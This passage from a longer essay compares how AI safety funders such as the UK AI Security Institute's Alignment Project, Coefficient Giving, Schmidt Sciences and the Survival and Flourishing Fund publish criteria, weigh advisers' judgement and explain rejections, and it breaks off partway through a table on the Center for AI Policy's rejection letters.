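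The roughly 740 unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback, but the UK AI Security Institute allowed them to revise their proposals and apply again in later rounds. When it announced the grants, the Institute expected to open the next round in the summer. By August 2026, however, it said on its web page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

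### How specific the criteria are

In its 2025 technical call for proposals, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, set much more precise criteria for particular topics than the Alignment Project did. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months. According to the guide it published with the call, a proposed control evaluation had to pit two teams against each other on tasks resembling valuable real work. Proposals on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, had to test whether an adversary with full access to the model's internals could recover that knowledge. Two competent readers would usually agree about whether a proposal met these requirements.

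These criteria are requirements for doing the work properly. Open Philanthropy had already mostly settled the question of impact by choosing the topics. It starred eight of the 21 areas, put a dagger on three and left ten unmarked, and it encouraged anyone considering more than one area to avoid the daggered ones. It described the areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", not as the most important ones, and expected to fund some work outside them. Freeman's concession about elites designing the formal structure applies here, although Open Philanthropy acknowledged this publicly.

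Outsiders may have some part in writing such lists. MATS, a research training programme, says in its listing *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* that trainees placed with Coefficient's technical team could draft a section of a future call, under a mentor's guidance and after collecting the views of many people outside the organisation. Those people are probably already established in the field, so consulting them adds more views but not necessarily heterodox ones. The Alignment Project's list had a similar bias. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute warned readers not to treat the amount of detail on a topic as a sign of its importance, because much of the variation reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on.

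By contrast, the AI governance call, which opened in 2024, covered six broad subjects, including law, international governance and company policy, and had general criteria. Open Philanthropy listed theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, awareness of the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Under theory of change, it asked whether the project had "a plausible strategy" for making a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe, and whether the planned activities followed from that strategy. It called the list "non-exhaustive" and evaluated applications "holistically", so it could reject an applicant who did well on all six criteria because of something not on the list.

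At the first stage, the grantmakers concentrated on the first three considerations, two of which, track record and strategic judgement, are about the applicant. Reputation can therefore count under written criteria, as it can when funders rely on trusted advisers, but with written criteria applicants know that it counts and can supply evidence. Someone without a record of good research could still apply with a well-scoped project, preferably one with named, experienced advisers.

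The definition of strategic judgement included "reasoning transparency", which means showing how you reached a conclusion and how sure you are of it, and being "scope sensitive", which means caring about the size of an effect. Both terms are common in effective altruism. The funder added that familiarity with its general outlook would probably improve an applicant's odds, though it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. It also supplied a reading list. This guidance supports both sides of the dispute, because outsiders could use it to quickly learn what insiders pick up from friends, but also to learn which vocabulary to adopt.

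Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that supports scientific research, fell between the two. For its call on the science of trustworthy AI, with proposals due in May 2026, it offered up to $1 million in a lower tier and $1 million to more than $5 million in a higher one. Schmidt Sciences (2026) named six considerations, which staff and external reviewers would again apply "holistically": fit with its research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility, the team and cost-effectiveness.

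More usefully, it listed common reasons why proposals fail. Some proposals offered a benchmark without a credible argument that it measured what it was supposed to. Others promised to "explore" something without describing experiments, analyses or baselines, or never explained what people would learn if the project failed. An applicant can check her draft for these faults far more easily than she can judge its potential impact. A rejected applicant could also use the list to dispute the decision, because it is easier to show that a proposal contains a baseline than that it is important.

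A newer call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has a looser impact criterion than Schmidt's own call. It was a joint effort with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Google.org, with a deadline in August 2026. It offered up to $1 million for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents, deployed by different people, interact. Much of its list of criteria matches Schmidt's almost word for word. But under potential impact, Schmidt's call required a project to advance the science *and* have a plausible argument for why it would reduce risks from the most capable AI systems. In the joint call, a project could advance scientific understanding *or* improve people's ability to understand, evaluate or control the risks. A theorist with no good account of who would use her theorem could therefore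 meet the joint call's criterion but not Schmidt's.

Unlike the others, the joint call required applicants to show "philanthropic fit", meaning a market or incentive failure that made companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves. This criterion favours work that AI companies neglect, and much heterodox research would qualify.

These funders don't all want quite the same things, so publishing their criteria does more than push researchers harder in one direction. Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), excluded policy and governance, for which Coefficient had a separate call. It also excluded ad hoc searches for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safety training, whereas Coefficient had starred work on jailbreaks, provided it found competent, goal-directed misbehaviour. A researcher who reads both lists can send her proposal to the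 right funder. But there were fewer independent judgements than calls, because Schmidt Sciences ran its own call, belonged to the Alignment Project's coalition and managed the joint call.

### Which proposals the criteria cover

Coefficient advised past grantees to skip the governance form and first contact the grantmaker who had handled their last request. That grantmaker might direct them to "a different process". This is reasonable, since the grantmaker already knows their work and a form would waste time. But newcomers and past grantees might therefore face different procedures, only one of which was public.

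The threshold also moved while the criteria stayed the same. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that applications to the governance call had overwhelmed its staff and that it was raising the bar. It would now reject some proposals it would previously have taken further. It also warned in the technical call that the bar would rise for late proposals as staff moved to other work. The same proposal could therefore succeed one month and fail the next, even if every reviewer applied the criteria faithfully. Written criteria describe what makes one proposal better than another, but seldom specify how good a proposal has to be. Because Open Philanthropy announced the changes, applicants could tell that a rejection might have nothing to do with quality.

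Coefficient could recommend strong governance proposals to more than 20 other philanthropists, but it couldn't promise their money. In 2024 these donors, taken together, didn't act on most of the recommendations they received. An applicant who satisfied Coefficient's staff might still depend on the other donors' unpublished preferences.

On January 25, 2026, Coefficient closed the governance call. It expected its total giving to AI governance to keep growing that year, but it wanted more of its staff to look for important gaps and fill them. It thought it would probably open further governance calls at some point. Meanwhile, it was giving out a larger budget with no open governance call. This matters more than any wording in the criteria, because criteria can bind a funder only on the grants they cover. Coefficient had a good reason for the change, though, because it can't find the organisation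 the field most needs by assessing incoming proposals if nobody has founded that organisation yet.

Applicants also rely on a funder's announced budget. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, planned to grant $8 million to $10 million in total through a call for proposals on AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning. Less than three weeks after the call closed in early February 2026, it announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund. It promised to finish evaluating the proposals it had received, but warned that it would probably fund fewer of them than planned. Some applicants who fully met the criteria were presumably rejected because of this change of strategy.

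### Reasons and review

None of these funders promised rejected applicants an explanation. The Alignment Project ruled out individual feedback on unsuccessful applications. Coefficient ruled it out for most expressions of interest in governance and most rejected proposals in forecasting, because it wanted staff to spend their time on the most promising ones. In the technical call, some applicants got a "revise and resubmit" response, a sign that the idea has a chance.

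Lack of time is a weaker reason than it seems for not giving rejected applicants a short explanation. A reviewer who has just judged an application on five criteria could take a few seconds to tick the one that led to its rejection. Even at a minute each, ticking boxes for 740 applicants would take about 12 hours. A tick explains little and would prompt some angry emails, but it would tell the applicant whether to rewrite her plan or find a more experienced partner.

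Independent review was a little more common than giving reasons. Besides the Alignment Project's panel, Schmidt Sciences used external reviewers, and Coefficient reserved the right to consult outside advisers of its choice. These people all help the funder decide. None of the calls offered an appeal to someone who could examine a decision afterwards, although a public body such as the Institute may also have to answer to the courts. The joint call did not accept letters of support, which limits the influence of reputation.

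| Condition | Alignment Project | Coefficient, technical | Coefficient, governance | Schmidt Sciences | Joint multi-agent call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published beforehand | Yes, except coalition funders' own criteria; no separate list for the second stage | Yes | Yes, but the list is open-ended | Yes | Yes, but individual funders may add limits |
| Specific | Partly; no weights | Very, within many topics; little on comparing impact | Weakly | Partly; helpful list of common faults | Partly |
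| Applied to every proposal | Promised, but funders may add their own scoring | Preferred topics, with exceptions; bar rises over time | Bar rose in October 2024; past grantees may take another route | Same considerations in both tiers, higher bar in the upper one | Same list for both tiers |
| Reasons disclosed | Not to unsuccessful applicants | No promise; some invitations to revise | Not for most expressions of interest | No promise | No promise |
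| Independent review | Panel for the 101 on the shortlist; no appeal | No promise | Outside advisers if the funder wants them; no appeal | External reviewers; no appeal | No promise |

The funders do best on the first row and worst on the fourth, roughly as a critic of written criteria would predict. Judging only by their text, the calls for proposals steer researchers more than they protect them.

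Published criteria are promises, and funders' practice may differ from them. A grantmaker may spend an hour on the phone giving a rejected applicant feedback that no web page mentioned, and a reviewer may decide on instinct and fill in the five scores afterwards. Disputes about decisions, such as the rejection of the Center for AI Policy's application, are better evidence of how funders behave.

### A hypothetical agent-foundations proposal

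Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for an agent to have goals and beliefs and to choose rationally, including agents much more capable than any that exist. Its supporters hope to learn what would make such an agent safe before anyone builds one. Most of the work involves no experiments on current models, so it is a good test of how heterodox researchers could use these criteria.

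Suppose two little-known researchers ask for £300,000 for 18 months of work, and every funder turns them down. They planned to define when a system that can rewrite itself will keep its goals, and to prove conditions under which it would still accept correction from people. They expected to produce two papers and no software. If they had succeeded, developers could have checked whether a training method meets the conditions.

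The researchers might first complain that the funders are prejudiced against theory. This complaint would be strongest against the Alignment Project. When an applicant asked whether it favoured theoretical or empirical studies, the UK AI Security Institute answered, "No preference; both are viable." The Institute also denied favouring immediate impact over long-term effects, and on its priorities page it welcomed projects outside the problems listed there. If a reviewer had written "too theoretical" on the form, the researchers could point to a clear contradiction.

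The same complaint would mostly fail against Coefficient's technical call, though the researchers could cite some encouraging passages. In discussing techniques that might scale to superintelligence, Open Philanthropy said the remaining problems seemed to require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how AI systems behave. In a footnote to its original version of the call, it even answered the usual objection that such research can take decades to become useful, noting that AI progress might be slow, that society might slow it down, or that AI assistants might speed up the theory. But the proposal belongs under "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", one of the topics marked with a dagger, which had a high bar. Projects also had to study large language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them. Since the funder published this bar, the researchers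 can argue that it was in the wrong place but not that it was hidden.

This counts against the view that publishing criteria constrains funders, because a rejected applicant has less grounds to accuse a funder of breaking its word when the funder has stated its bias frankly. The applicant still benefits from the disclosure, since she could have read the note marked with a dagger in five minutes and written only the 300 words that the first stage required.

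A second complaint would be that the reviewers overlooked the proposal's route to impact. The Alignment Project accepted research papers as deliverables, and its guidance counted dissemination as part of a pathway, so two papers and a plan to present them arguably satisfy the wording of the actionable test. The guidance also mentions "tangible" outputs and the needs of industry and regulators, so a reviewer could answer that a theorem about idealised agents isn't tangible or meets no such need. The Project also paid grantees monthly in arrears against milestones, which are hard to set for a proof because its form is hard to predict months ahead.

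If they applied to Schmidt Sciences, the researchers could point to a question in its agenda that is close to their own, about when "goal" is the right abstraction for predicting what an AI system will do. They could also show that they had explained what people would learn if the proof failed. But they would have no experiments or baselines, and their argument that the work would reduce risks from real systems has several steps, any of which a reviewer could call implausible. In the agenda's section on overseeing superhuman systems, Schmidt said that most work so far had been theoretical and that it wanted more empirical research.

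The "or" in the joint call would let them skip that argument if their proposal didn't concern a single agent. They could change it to cover two agents with different owners, each able to inspect the other's code. Agent-foundations researchers do study that problem, and the new version might well be good, but it would not be the project they thought most important.

The calls also contain sentences that would defeat almost any complaint. Every funder wanted a capable team, and the Institute warned that applicants without evidence of delivering work in the field were less likely to succeed. Four of the five calls use some form of the word "holistically". Coefficient's list for governance was non-exhaustive, and the Alignment Project's funders could use criteria of their own. Most importantly, the two researchers don't know which complaint to make. The statement "No preference; both are viable"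 would help them only if someone told them they had been rejected for being theoretical.

Other people could still check the Institute's grants against that sentence. The Institute named all its grantees, so anyone can sort the 60 projects into theoretical and empirical ones. To check for a preference, they would also need to know how many of the 800 applications were theoretical, which the announcement didn't include. If, hypothetically, 160 were theoretical and 12 of those won grants, theorists and everyone else had the same success rate, 7.5 percent. If only three won, theorists succeeded about 2 percent of the time and everyone else about 9 percent. Weaker proposals might explain that gap, but the Institute would have a specific promise to defend. It could publish the missing number without revealing anything about individual applicants.

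## How funding through trusted advisers works

A rejected applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund has much less written guidance to cite in disputing the decision than an applicant to the Alignment Project. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, publishes his philanthropic priorities, and evaluators judge applications by his goals, according to *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and four-time evaluator. But the fund has no rubric for scoring proposals. It combines the opinions of people Tallinn trusts through an elaborate procedure called the S-Process, because software simulates where the money would go.

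### The S-Process

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund use one form to apply for both the main evaluation round and a speculation grant, a quick grant that usually arrives within a month of approval. Speculators, who approve these grants, each have a budget and may stay anonymous. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chose each speculator. The fund guarantees an application a place in the main round only if a speculator approves it. A recommender, one of the outside evaluators in that round, can add an application that no speculator approved, but this is rare.

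The fund reports that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. This figure covers only applications that reached evaluation, so it doesn't show how many failed at the first step or what chance an applicant has of getting a speculation grant. A heterodox researcher needs to convince only one speculator, but speculators have a reason to guess what the recommenders will like, because the main round can replenish their budgets. They make their grants before they know who the recommenders will be. A researcher who works alone also needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that agrees to receive the money for her.

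The funders then agree on four to twelve recommenders, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. In 2021, Tallinn looked for varied perspectives and a mix of newcomers and veterans, and made part of the choice at random. For 2026, the fund estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million. Six of the main round's twelve recommenders were for the Main Track, which had $10 million to $20 million. The Freedom Track and the Fairness Track each had three recommenders and $2 million to $4 million. All twelve recommenders could support any eligible application. The remaining $6 million to $12 million was for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which had their own recommenders.

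The recommenders start by saying which applications they want to investigate and declaring any conflicts of interest. The others vote on whether a person with a conflict must stand aside. In the 2021 round, someone who stood aside could answer questions about an organisation but couldn't join the discussion or fund it. Losing that person's support hurt the organisation less than losing a vote on a committee would, because any other recommender could still fund it.

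Each recommender then gives every application she wants to support a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good she thinks the next dollar would do once the project has received a given amount. The software doesn't let the curve rise, so she can't say that the second $50,000 would do more good than the first. This restriction is reasonable for most projects, but it fits badly if a project is useless until it has enough money to hire someone for a year. Over several meetings, the recommenders share their views, argue about the applications they disagree about most, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends.

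Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values the next dollar each of them directs. The software then works out the grants as if it were allocating $1,000 at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the recommender whose next dollar Tallinn values most at that point, and from her to the project where she values it most.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommender directs $150,000 and nobody else wants to fund her two favourite projects. She values the first dollar for a strange theory project at 9 and the first dollar for an established lab at 6. She thinks the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $150,000 for the theory project and $300,000 for the lab. The software gives each dollar to the project with the higher marginal value, so the two values end up equal. That happens at 4.5, when the theory project has 150,000 × (1 − 4.5/9)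 = $75,000 and the lab has 300,000 × (1 − 4.5/6) = $75,000.

| | Theory project | Established lab |
|---|---|---|
| She directs $150,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Tallinn trusts her less, so she directs $75,000 | $56,250 | $18,750 |
| She directs $150,000 and thinks the theory project could use $300,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 |

When Tallinn halves a recommender's budget, her favourite applicant loses only a quarter of its grant, because it is funded first. The last row shows why applicants benefit from asking for a lot. If the theorists persuade her that they could use twice as much money, their grant rises by 60 percent, even though she values their first dollar the same as before. A careful recommender can correct for this effect by drawing a steeper curve, if she has time to notice it.

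Tallinn makes the final decision, which discourages recommenders from hiding their enthusiasm for a popular organisation so that others will fund it and they can spend their own share elsewhere. Oliver Habryka, who helped design the S-Process, explains in Austin Chen's interview *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that the funder can look at the recommenders' reasoning and give less money to anyone who does this. Tallinn can also adjust the final amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) says that funders may make grants the process didn't endorse and have the final say on whether to follow its recommendations.

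The 2025 round suggests that a funder's weights can matter a great deal. The fund had expected the Freedom Track's three recommenders to direct $2 million to $4 million. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), they directed $14 million, or 41 percent of the total, while the Fairness Track's three directed $1.8 million. A nearly eightfold difference between two groups of three people would be hard to get if Tallinn had valued them equally, though some of it may come from the recommenders' own curves, since a person who sees few good projects will direct little money.

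The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, was recommended for $1.607 million in that round, mostly as a pledge to match other people's donations. The Freedom Track supplied $1.561 million of it, the Main Track $46,000 and the Fairness Track nothing. Two of the Main Track's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. If the conflict rules still worked as they had in 2021, neither could have funded it, which would fit the Main Track's small contribution. Outsiders can see the overlap because both men agreed to be named, but they can't see how the other recommenders voted on MIRI.

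Recommenders also have little time to assess each application. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the 2026 recommenders faced more than 200 applications, even after the speculators had filtered them, and were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the job, or about nine minutes per application if they held no meetings. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt short of time. A recommender with nine minutes will find it much easier to support someone whose work she has followed for years than a stranger with an unfamiliar theory.

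Some of the fund's grants bypass this process. Since 2024, it has had an Initiative Committee that makes grants without receiving or requiring applications, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The people who manage the process also have discretion. Habryka says they held back speculation grants in 2026 from about 25 advocacy groups that had been expecting them.

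### Averages and enthusiasts

The Long-Term Future Fund also relies on its evaluators' judgement, but it combines their opinions differently. One fund manager investigates an application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The fund makes the grant if the average score is above a bar. The fund described this system in 2023, when it last reported the bar. It was then 2.9, up from between 2.0 and 2.5 in earlier years.

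Suppose three managers score a proposal +5, +2 and +1. The average is about 2.67, so the fund rejects it. The same scores would have cleared the earlier bar, so the applicant could be rejected because the fund had less money, even if nobody thought worse of her idea. A proposal that all three managers score +3 passes, even though no manager is enthusiastic about it. The first proposal would pass if the manager who gave it +1 raised his score to +2. The manager who gave it +5 can't help any further, because +5 is the maximum.

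Under the S-Process, that manager could fund the project alone if she had money to direct and valued the project above her other options. The two lukewarm evaluators could spend their money elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intended this, and says the system generally favours things that at least one recommender is excited to fund over things that every recommender is excited about. For a heterodox researcher, this is probably the most attractive feature of any large AI safety funder, since unusual research tends to divide opinion.

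The same feature makes mistakes more likely. Suppose a project is harmful, and each of twelve recommenders has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it is excellent. If they err independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Averaging the scores protects against this. If two managers score a project +5 and the third thinks it would do some harm and scores it −2, the average is again 2.67 and the fund rejects it.

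Recommenders' errors aren't independent, and their meetings give them a chance to talk each other out of bad grants, but they can't veto a grant. In the first round of 2022, a recommender publicly disowned a $100,000 grant to the Earth Law Center. The fund marked the grant with an asterisk to show this, but still recommended it.

In practice the two methods overlap. The S-Process now includes an artificial participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages all the recommenders' curves with equal weight. In 2025 it accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. It supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, and nothing for MIRI. This is roughly what one would expect if many recommenders liked FAR.AI somewhat and a few liked MIRI a lot.

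The Long-Term Future Fund has also begun to distribute money through a version of the S-Process. It is contributing about $2 million to the first round of a new platform that uses this method, according to the platform's announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka 2026). The platform has also imported some of the fund's recent applications, so a proposal that averaged 2.67 at the fund might be considered again by people who don't need to agree with each other.

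### Nominations, private advice and regranting

Both of these funds let strangers apply. FAR.AI also makes grants, but only by nomination. A researcher can't send it a proposal, so she depends on someone with the right connections to know her work and nominate her. Nominations save everybody time, since a person who already understands the research can vouch for it in a paragraph. But a researcher whom nobody nominates never receives a rejection, so she has no decision to challenge.

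Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors in private. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, a blog post by someone who has long helped AI safety projects raise money, criticised Longview for having no application process and publishing few examples of its grants. A Longview grantmaker replied that there wasn't great public evidence that its work was useful, but offered to share much more with anyone strongly considering giving over $100,000 to AI safety, or closely advising such a person. The reviewer pointed out that people are often asked without warning to recommend an adviser to a rich acquaintance, so they can't know in advance that they qualify for this information.

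Habryka doubts that private advice suits unconventional projects, even though the adviser doesn't have to defend them in public. In Chen's interview, he argued that Longview has to choose grants that will look credible to donors who don't know the field, and that this excludes most of the best ones. He was planning a rival platform at the time, so his view should be discounted somewhat. But the incentive he describes is real, because an adviser whose influence depends on a donor's confidence loses more from one embarrassing recommendation than from passing over ten good projects the donor never hears about.

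Manifund, a nonprofit funding website, gives budgets to people called regrantors, so a single enthusiastic regrantor can fund a project without persuading a committee. This process is far more public than Longview's advice because visitors to the site can browse unfunded proposals and see which regrantor backed a project.

Applicants can still misunderstand their chances. *An Opinionated Review* complained that a proposal on Manifund might never be read by anyone with a budget, and that many of the best regrantors seemed inactive. Manifund replied that getting significant money there was about as hard as at other AI safety funders. It agreed that its regrantors were less active than it would like, but said they make many of their grants in the last months of the year. An applicant who posts a proposal in March might reasonably conclude by June that no regrantor likes it, when the regrantors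 haven't started spending yet.

The two sides also disagreed about who should be a regrantor. The reviewer thought Manifund had chosen some people for their fame and that some of them had terrible ideas about AI. Manifund defended its choices as pluralistic and asked the reviewer to judge regrantors by their grants. Under regranting, the choice of people largely determines what gets funded, as criteria do elsewhere, so the two sides were also disagreeing about what the money was for.

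In 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy delegated a narrower question to advisers: how much to give MIRI. Its staff had published their doubts about MIRI's research, but they let the Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the amount. The 2020 grant was $7.7 million over two years. Open Philanthropy explained publicly that it saw the general pros and cons much as before, and that the figure came from the committee's combined judgement.

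Readers could see who had decided, but not why MIRI should get $7.7 million instead of $3 million or $15 million. There may have been no single argument for that amount. If one adviser favours a large grant because she thinks MIRI's theory is promising, and another favours a small one just to keep a good team together, the combined figure doesn't follow from either argument. Someone who refuted one of them wouldn't know how much the grant should change.

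### The case for expert discretion

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made an influential case for discretion in his 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*. He compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, an heiress who paid for much of the research behind the contraceptive pill when few other people would. Karnofsky thought that a funder looking for such successes shouldn't insist on strong evidence, expert agreement or a full written justification before making a grant. He also wanted few people involved in each decision, because a compromise among many people is unlikely to be extraordinary, even if it is reasonable.

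A project with a 5 percent chance of producing 200 units of value has an expected value of 10 units, while a safe project with a 90 percent chance of producing 5 units has an expected value of 4.5. A funder should prefer the first, although it will probably fail. Written criteria such as clear outputs and a plausible route to impact tend to favour the second. A grantmaker with discretion can support the riskier project because she sees promise in it that she can't yet prove to a panel.

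But this also makes a good funder hard to distinguish from a bad one. Suppose that a skilled funder picks projects with a 5 percent chance of a hit and an unskilled one picks projects with a 1 percent chance. After ten grants, the skilled funder has a 60 percent chance of having had no hits, and the unskilled one 90 percent. Ten failures therefore favour the hypothesis that the funder is unskilled by a factor of only 1.5. Fifty failures would favour it by a factor of about 8, which is useful evidence if people can recognise a hit. They usually can in medicine, but often can't in AI safety, where even the final outcome is almost no evidence of whether a particular programme worked. A donor therefore has to judge a hits-based AI safety funder mainly by its reasoning, which is a good argument for publishing the reasoning even if the funder has no rubric.

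John Wentworth thinks that funders who understand the technical problem could back better work than by deferring to the consensus. His story includes a researcher, Alice, who has no results to show. A funder who could follow her reasoning might see that she had ruled out two natural approaches and was asking a better question than she had a year earlier. This would be hard to write into a criterion, since "is stuck in an interesting way" would also describe many people who are making no such progress.

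*An Opinionated Review* makes the related complaint that Open Philanthropy relies too much on credentials and other easily visible signs of merit, and urges it to hire people who can judge conceptual research on its technical merits. The review gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund one of its warmest assessments because the fund supports most of the work the reviewer finds really useful. Some funders in the review had given money to the reviewer's friends and to projects the reviewer had helped, though the reviewer didn't depend on any of these funders.

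The 2025 grants give this view some support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $244,000 for two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network, $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory and $258,000 for research led by Wentworth. Open Philanthropy's technical call that year had set a high bar for this kind of theoretical work. However, the grants don't show that discretion was the cause. Tallinn has long been interested in such research, and a donor with his taste could have published criteria that favored agent foundations. And a donor who trusted five specialists in control evaluations would have funded little theory, however much discretion they had.

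Wentworth's argument also applies to choosing advisers. A donor who doesn't understand alignment can't easily tell advisers who do from people who merely sound as if they do. Habryka believes that rich people usually solve this by hiring someone they already know well, because they can't trust a stranger with most of their fortune. Expertise may then have little to do with who gets the job, much as Freeman's informal elites rose through friendship rather than competence.

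Habryka's explanation of one grant shows how well a funder can use discretion. In 2019, as a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, he recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, then a graduate student working on impact measures, which are ways to penalise an AI system for having large side effects on the world. When he announced the grant, Habryka wrote publicly that he thought this research was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems of alignment.

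Habryka supported Turner because of how Turner had entered the field. Turner had worked through many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them online. He had started thinking about solutions before he finished studying the background, and had published his ideas early to get criticism. Habryka wanted more people to work like this, and said the grant endorsed Turner's way of working, not his research direction. A rubric that gave heavy weight to how the project would reduce risk would have forced Habryka to give a low score or pretend to believe in impact measures. Because he had discretion, he could fund a promising newcomer and say publicly exactly what he doubted.

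Habryka also recommended the grant because he had talked to alignment researchers he trusted, and several of them liked Turner's work. He didn't name them, but he said that without their support he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or at least not such a large one. A researcher with the same habits and equally good ideas might have got nothing if none of Habryka's acquaintances admired her work. Even a complete explanation of her rejection would have amounted to "nobody I trust told me this was good", which seems much harder to answer than an objection to her mathematics.

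### What an outsider can learn

To challenge a decision, an outsider needs to know who made it, whose advice that person relied on, and why. The systems differ a lot in which of these they reveal.

| System | Who decided | On whose word | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, with recommenders who are mostly named; speculators may be anonymous | Amounts by track, but not by person; no references | Mostly private, unless a recommender chooses to publish |
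| Long-Term Future Fund | A known group of managers, but not who gave which score | Sometimes described, as in Turner's case, without names | Published for some grants, seldom for rejections |
| FAR.AI nominations | FAR.AI | Someone had to nominate the researcher | Nothing for a researcher whom nobody nominated |
| Longview's private advice | The donor, who may be anonymous | Longview's staff, but not the people they consulted | Available to some large donors and their advisers |
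| Manifund | A named regrantor | The regrantor, who may have asked others privately | Often a public comment on a grant; silence on most rejections |
| Open Philanthropy's committee | The committee set the amount | The members' combined judgement, without individual votes | General pros and cons of MIRI, but not the reason for the figure |

Nine of the twelve recommenders in the 2025 S-Process agreed to be named, but the published table gives only totals for each track, so it doesn't show which recommenders were responsible for a grant. The Freedom Track's recommenders were Nell Watson, Mowshowitz and a third person who remained anonymous. MIRI's $1.561 million from that track could be the result of one person's recommendation or all three.

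Recommenders may publish their own assessments as long as they protect other people's anonymity and respect applicants' privacy. Mowshowitz has done this in long guides to the organisations he would consider funding. An applicant he evaluated may therefore learn far more than the Alignment Project told any of its unsuccessful applicants, but only because he also writes a popular newsletter.

In a discussion under the *Lightcone Commons* announcement, someone familiar with the fund's process explained that it also asks recommenders for some private feedback, positive or negative, for the organisations they evaluate. Since recommenders only have to skim most applications, many applicants presumably get little or none. The same discussion mentioned a rubric, which is a checklist of seven features that an AI tool uses to suggest improvements to recommenders' notes. So the fund has written standards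 for how recommenders explain their evaluations, but applicants don't see most of the explanations.

Habryka wants donors to see more. He thinks GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, earned donors' trust by letting them follow its reasoning, and that this helped persuade Moskovitz to give so much money through Open Philanthropy. This fits Porter's view that experts explain themselves when they need the confidence of strangers. Here the strangers are potential donors, such as the Anthropic employees who will soon be able to sell shares.

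His platform follows the same logic. Its first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the funders. A donor can read every application and almost every evaluation before committing any money, and can simulate where another million dollars would go. No donor or evaluator can veto another's grant. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money that donors direct through them, which gives them a financial reason to show donors good reasoning. They also decide who sees their evaluations. The announcement encourages them to share with the participating funders and other evaluators, but it contains no promise to show applicants anything. A researcher might therefore learn only that she got no money, even though a donor who will probably give at least $50,000 could read most of what the evaluators wrote about her proposal.

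## Disputes over particular AI safety grants

Rejected applicants seldom publish their rejection letters, since most hope to apply again. By 2025 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for strict AI safety laws, had little to lose by publishing its own. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that it would close unless it raised more money within 30 days. In June, when he could no longer pay his staff, he published what several funders had written when they turned CAIP down.

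CAIP did policy advocacy, so parts of its case, such as the tax rules on lobbying, do not apply to technical research. But it approached many of the same funders as technical researchers do, and one of them, Open Philanthropy, had published the considerations it used for AI governance grants. Readers can therefore compare a funder's refusal with its own stated standard, which is rarely possible.

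### What the funders wrote

CAIP started in 2023 with money from private donors and from Lightspeed Grants, which distributed some of Jaan Tallinn's money, according to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*. By Green-Lowe's count, its staff met with congressional offices 406 times in under two years and got three offices to accept edits to draft bills, none of which passed. He had an obvious interest in blaming the funders, and at first he hoped to bring in donations. However, he sent the main funders an advance copy of his account and several corrected factual errors, so his quotations are probably accurate.

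Open Philanthropy wrote the most informative letter. It praised CAIP's thinking on policy and called its lobbying record "better than we initially thought", though still not strong enough, and it doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes". It also said CAIP's counterfactual impact (what it achieved beyond what would have happened anyway) fell short of an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) organisations. These US nonprofits can lobby much more freely than charities, but their donors get no tax deduction, so money for them is scarce.

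Longview Philanthropy wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that Longview's donors couldn't afford to fund every AI policy opportunity that was more promising. It didn't say what made the others more promising. Macroscopic Ventures consulted its advisers and decided against a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter in March 2024 saying it had too many applications to give feedback.

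The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP before, passed on anonymous comments from its recommenders and allowed one round of questions. One recommender admitted, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me." This comment was more candid than anything in the other letters, but CAIP couldn't act on it without knowing who those people were or what they had said.

Green-Lowe went through Open Philanthropy's letter looking for the six considerations in its governance call.

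| Published consideration | Closest match in the letter |
|---|---|
| Theory of change | Possibly the remark that CAIP's strengths were "an imperfect match for its activities" |
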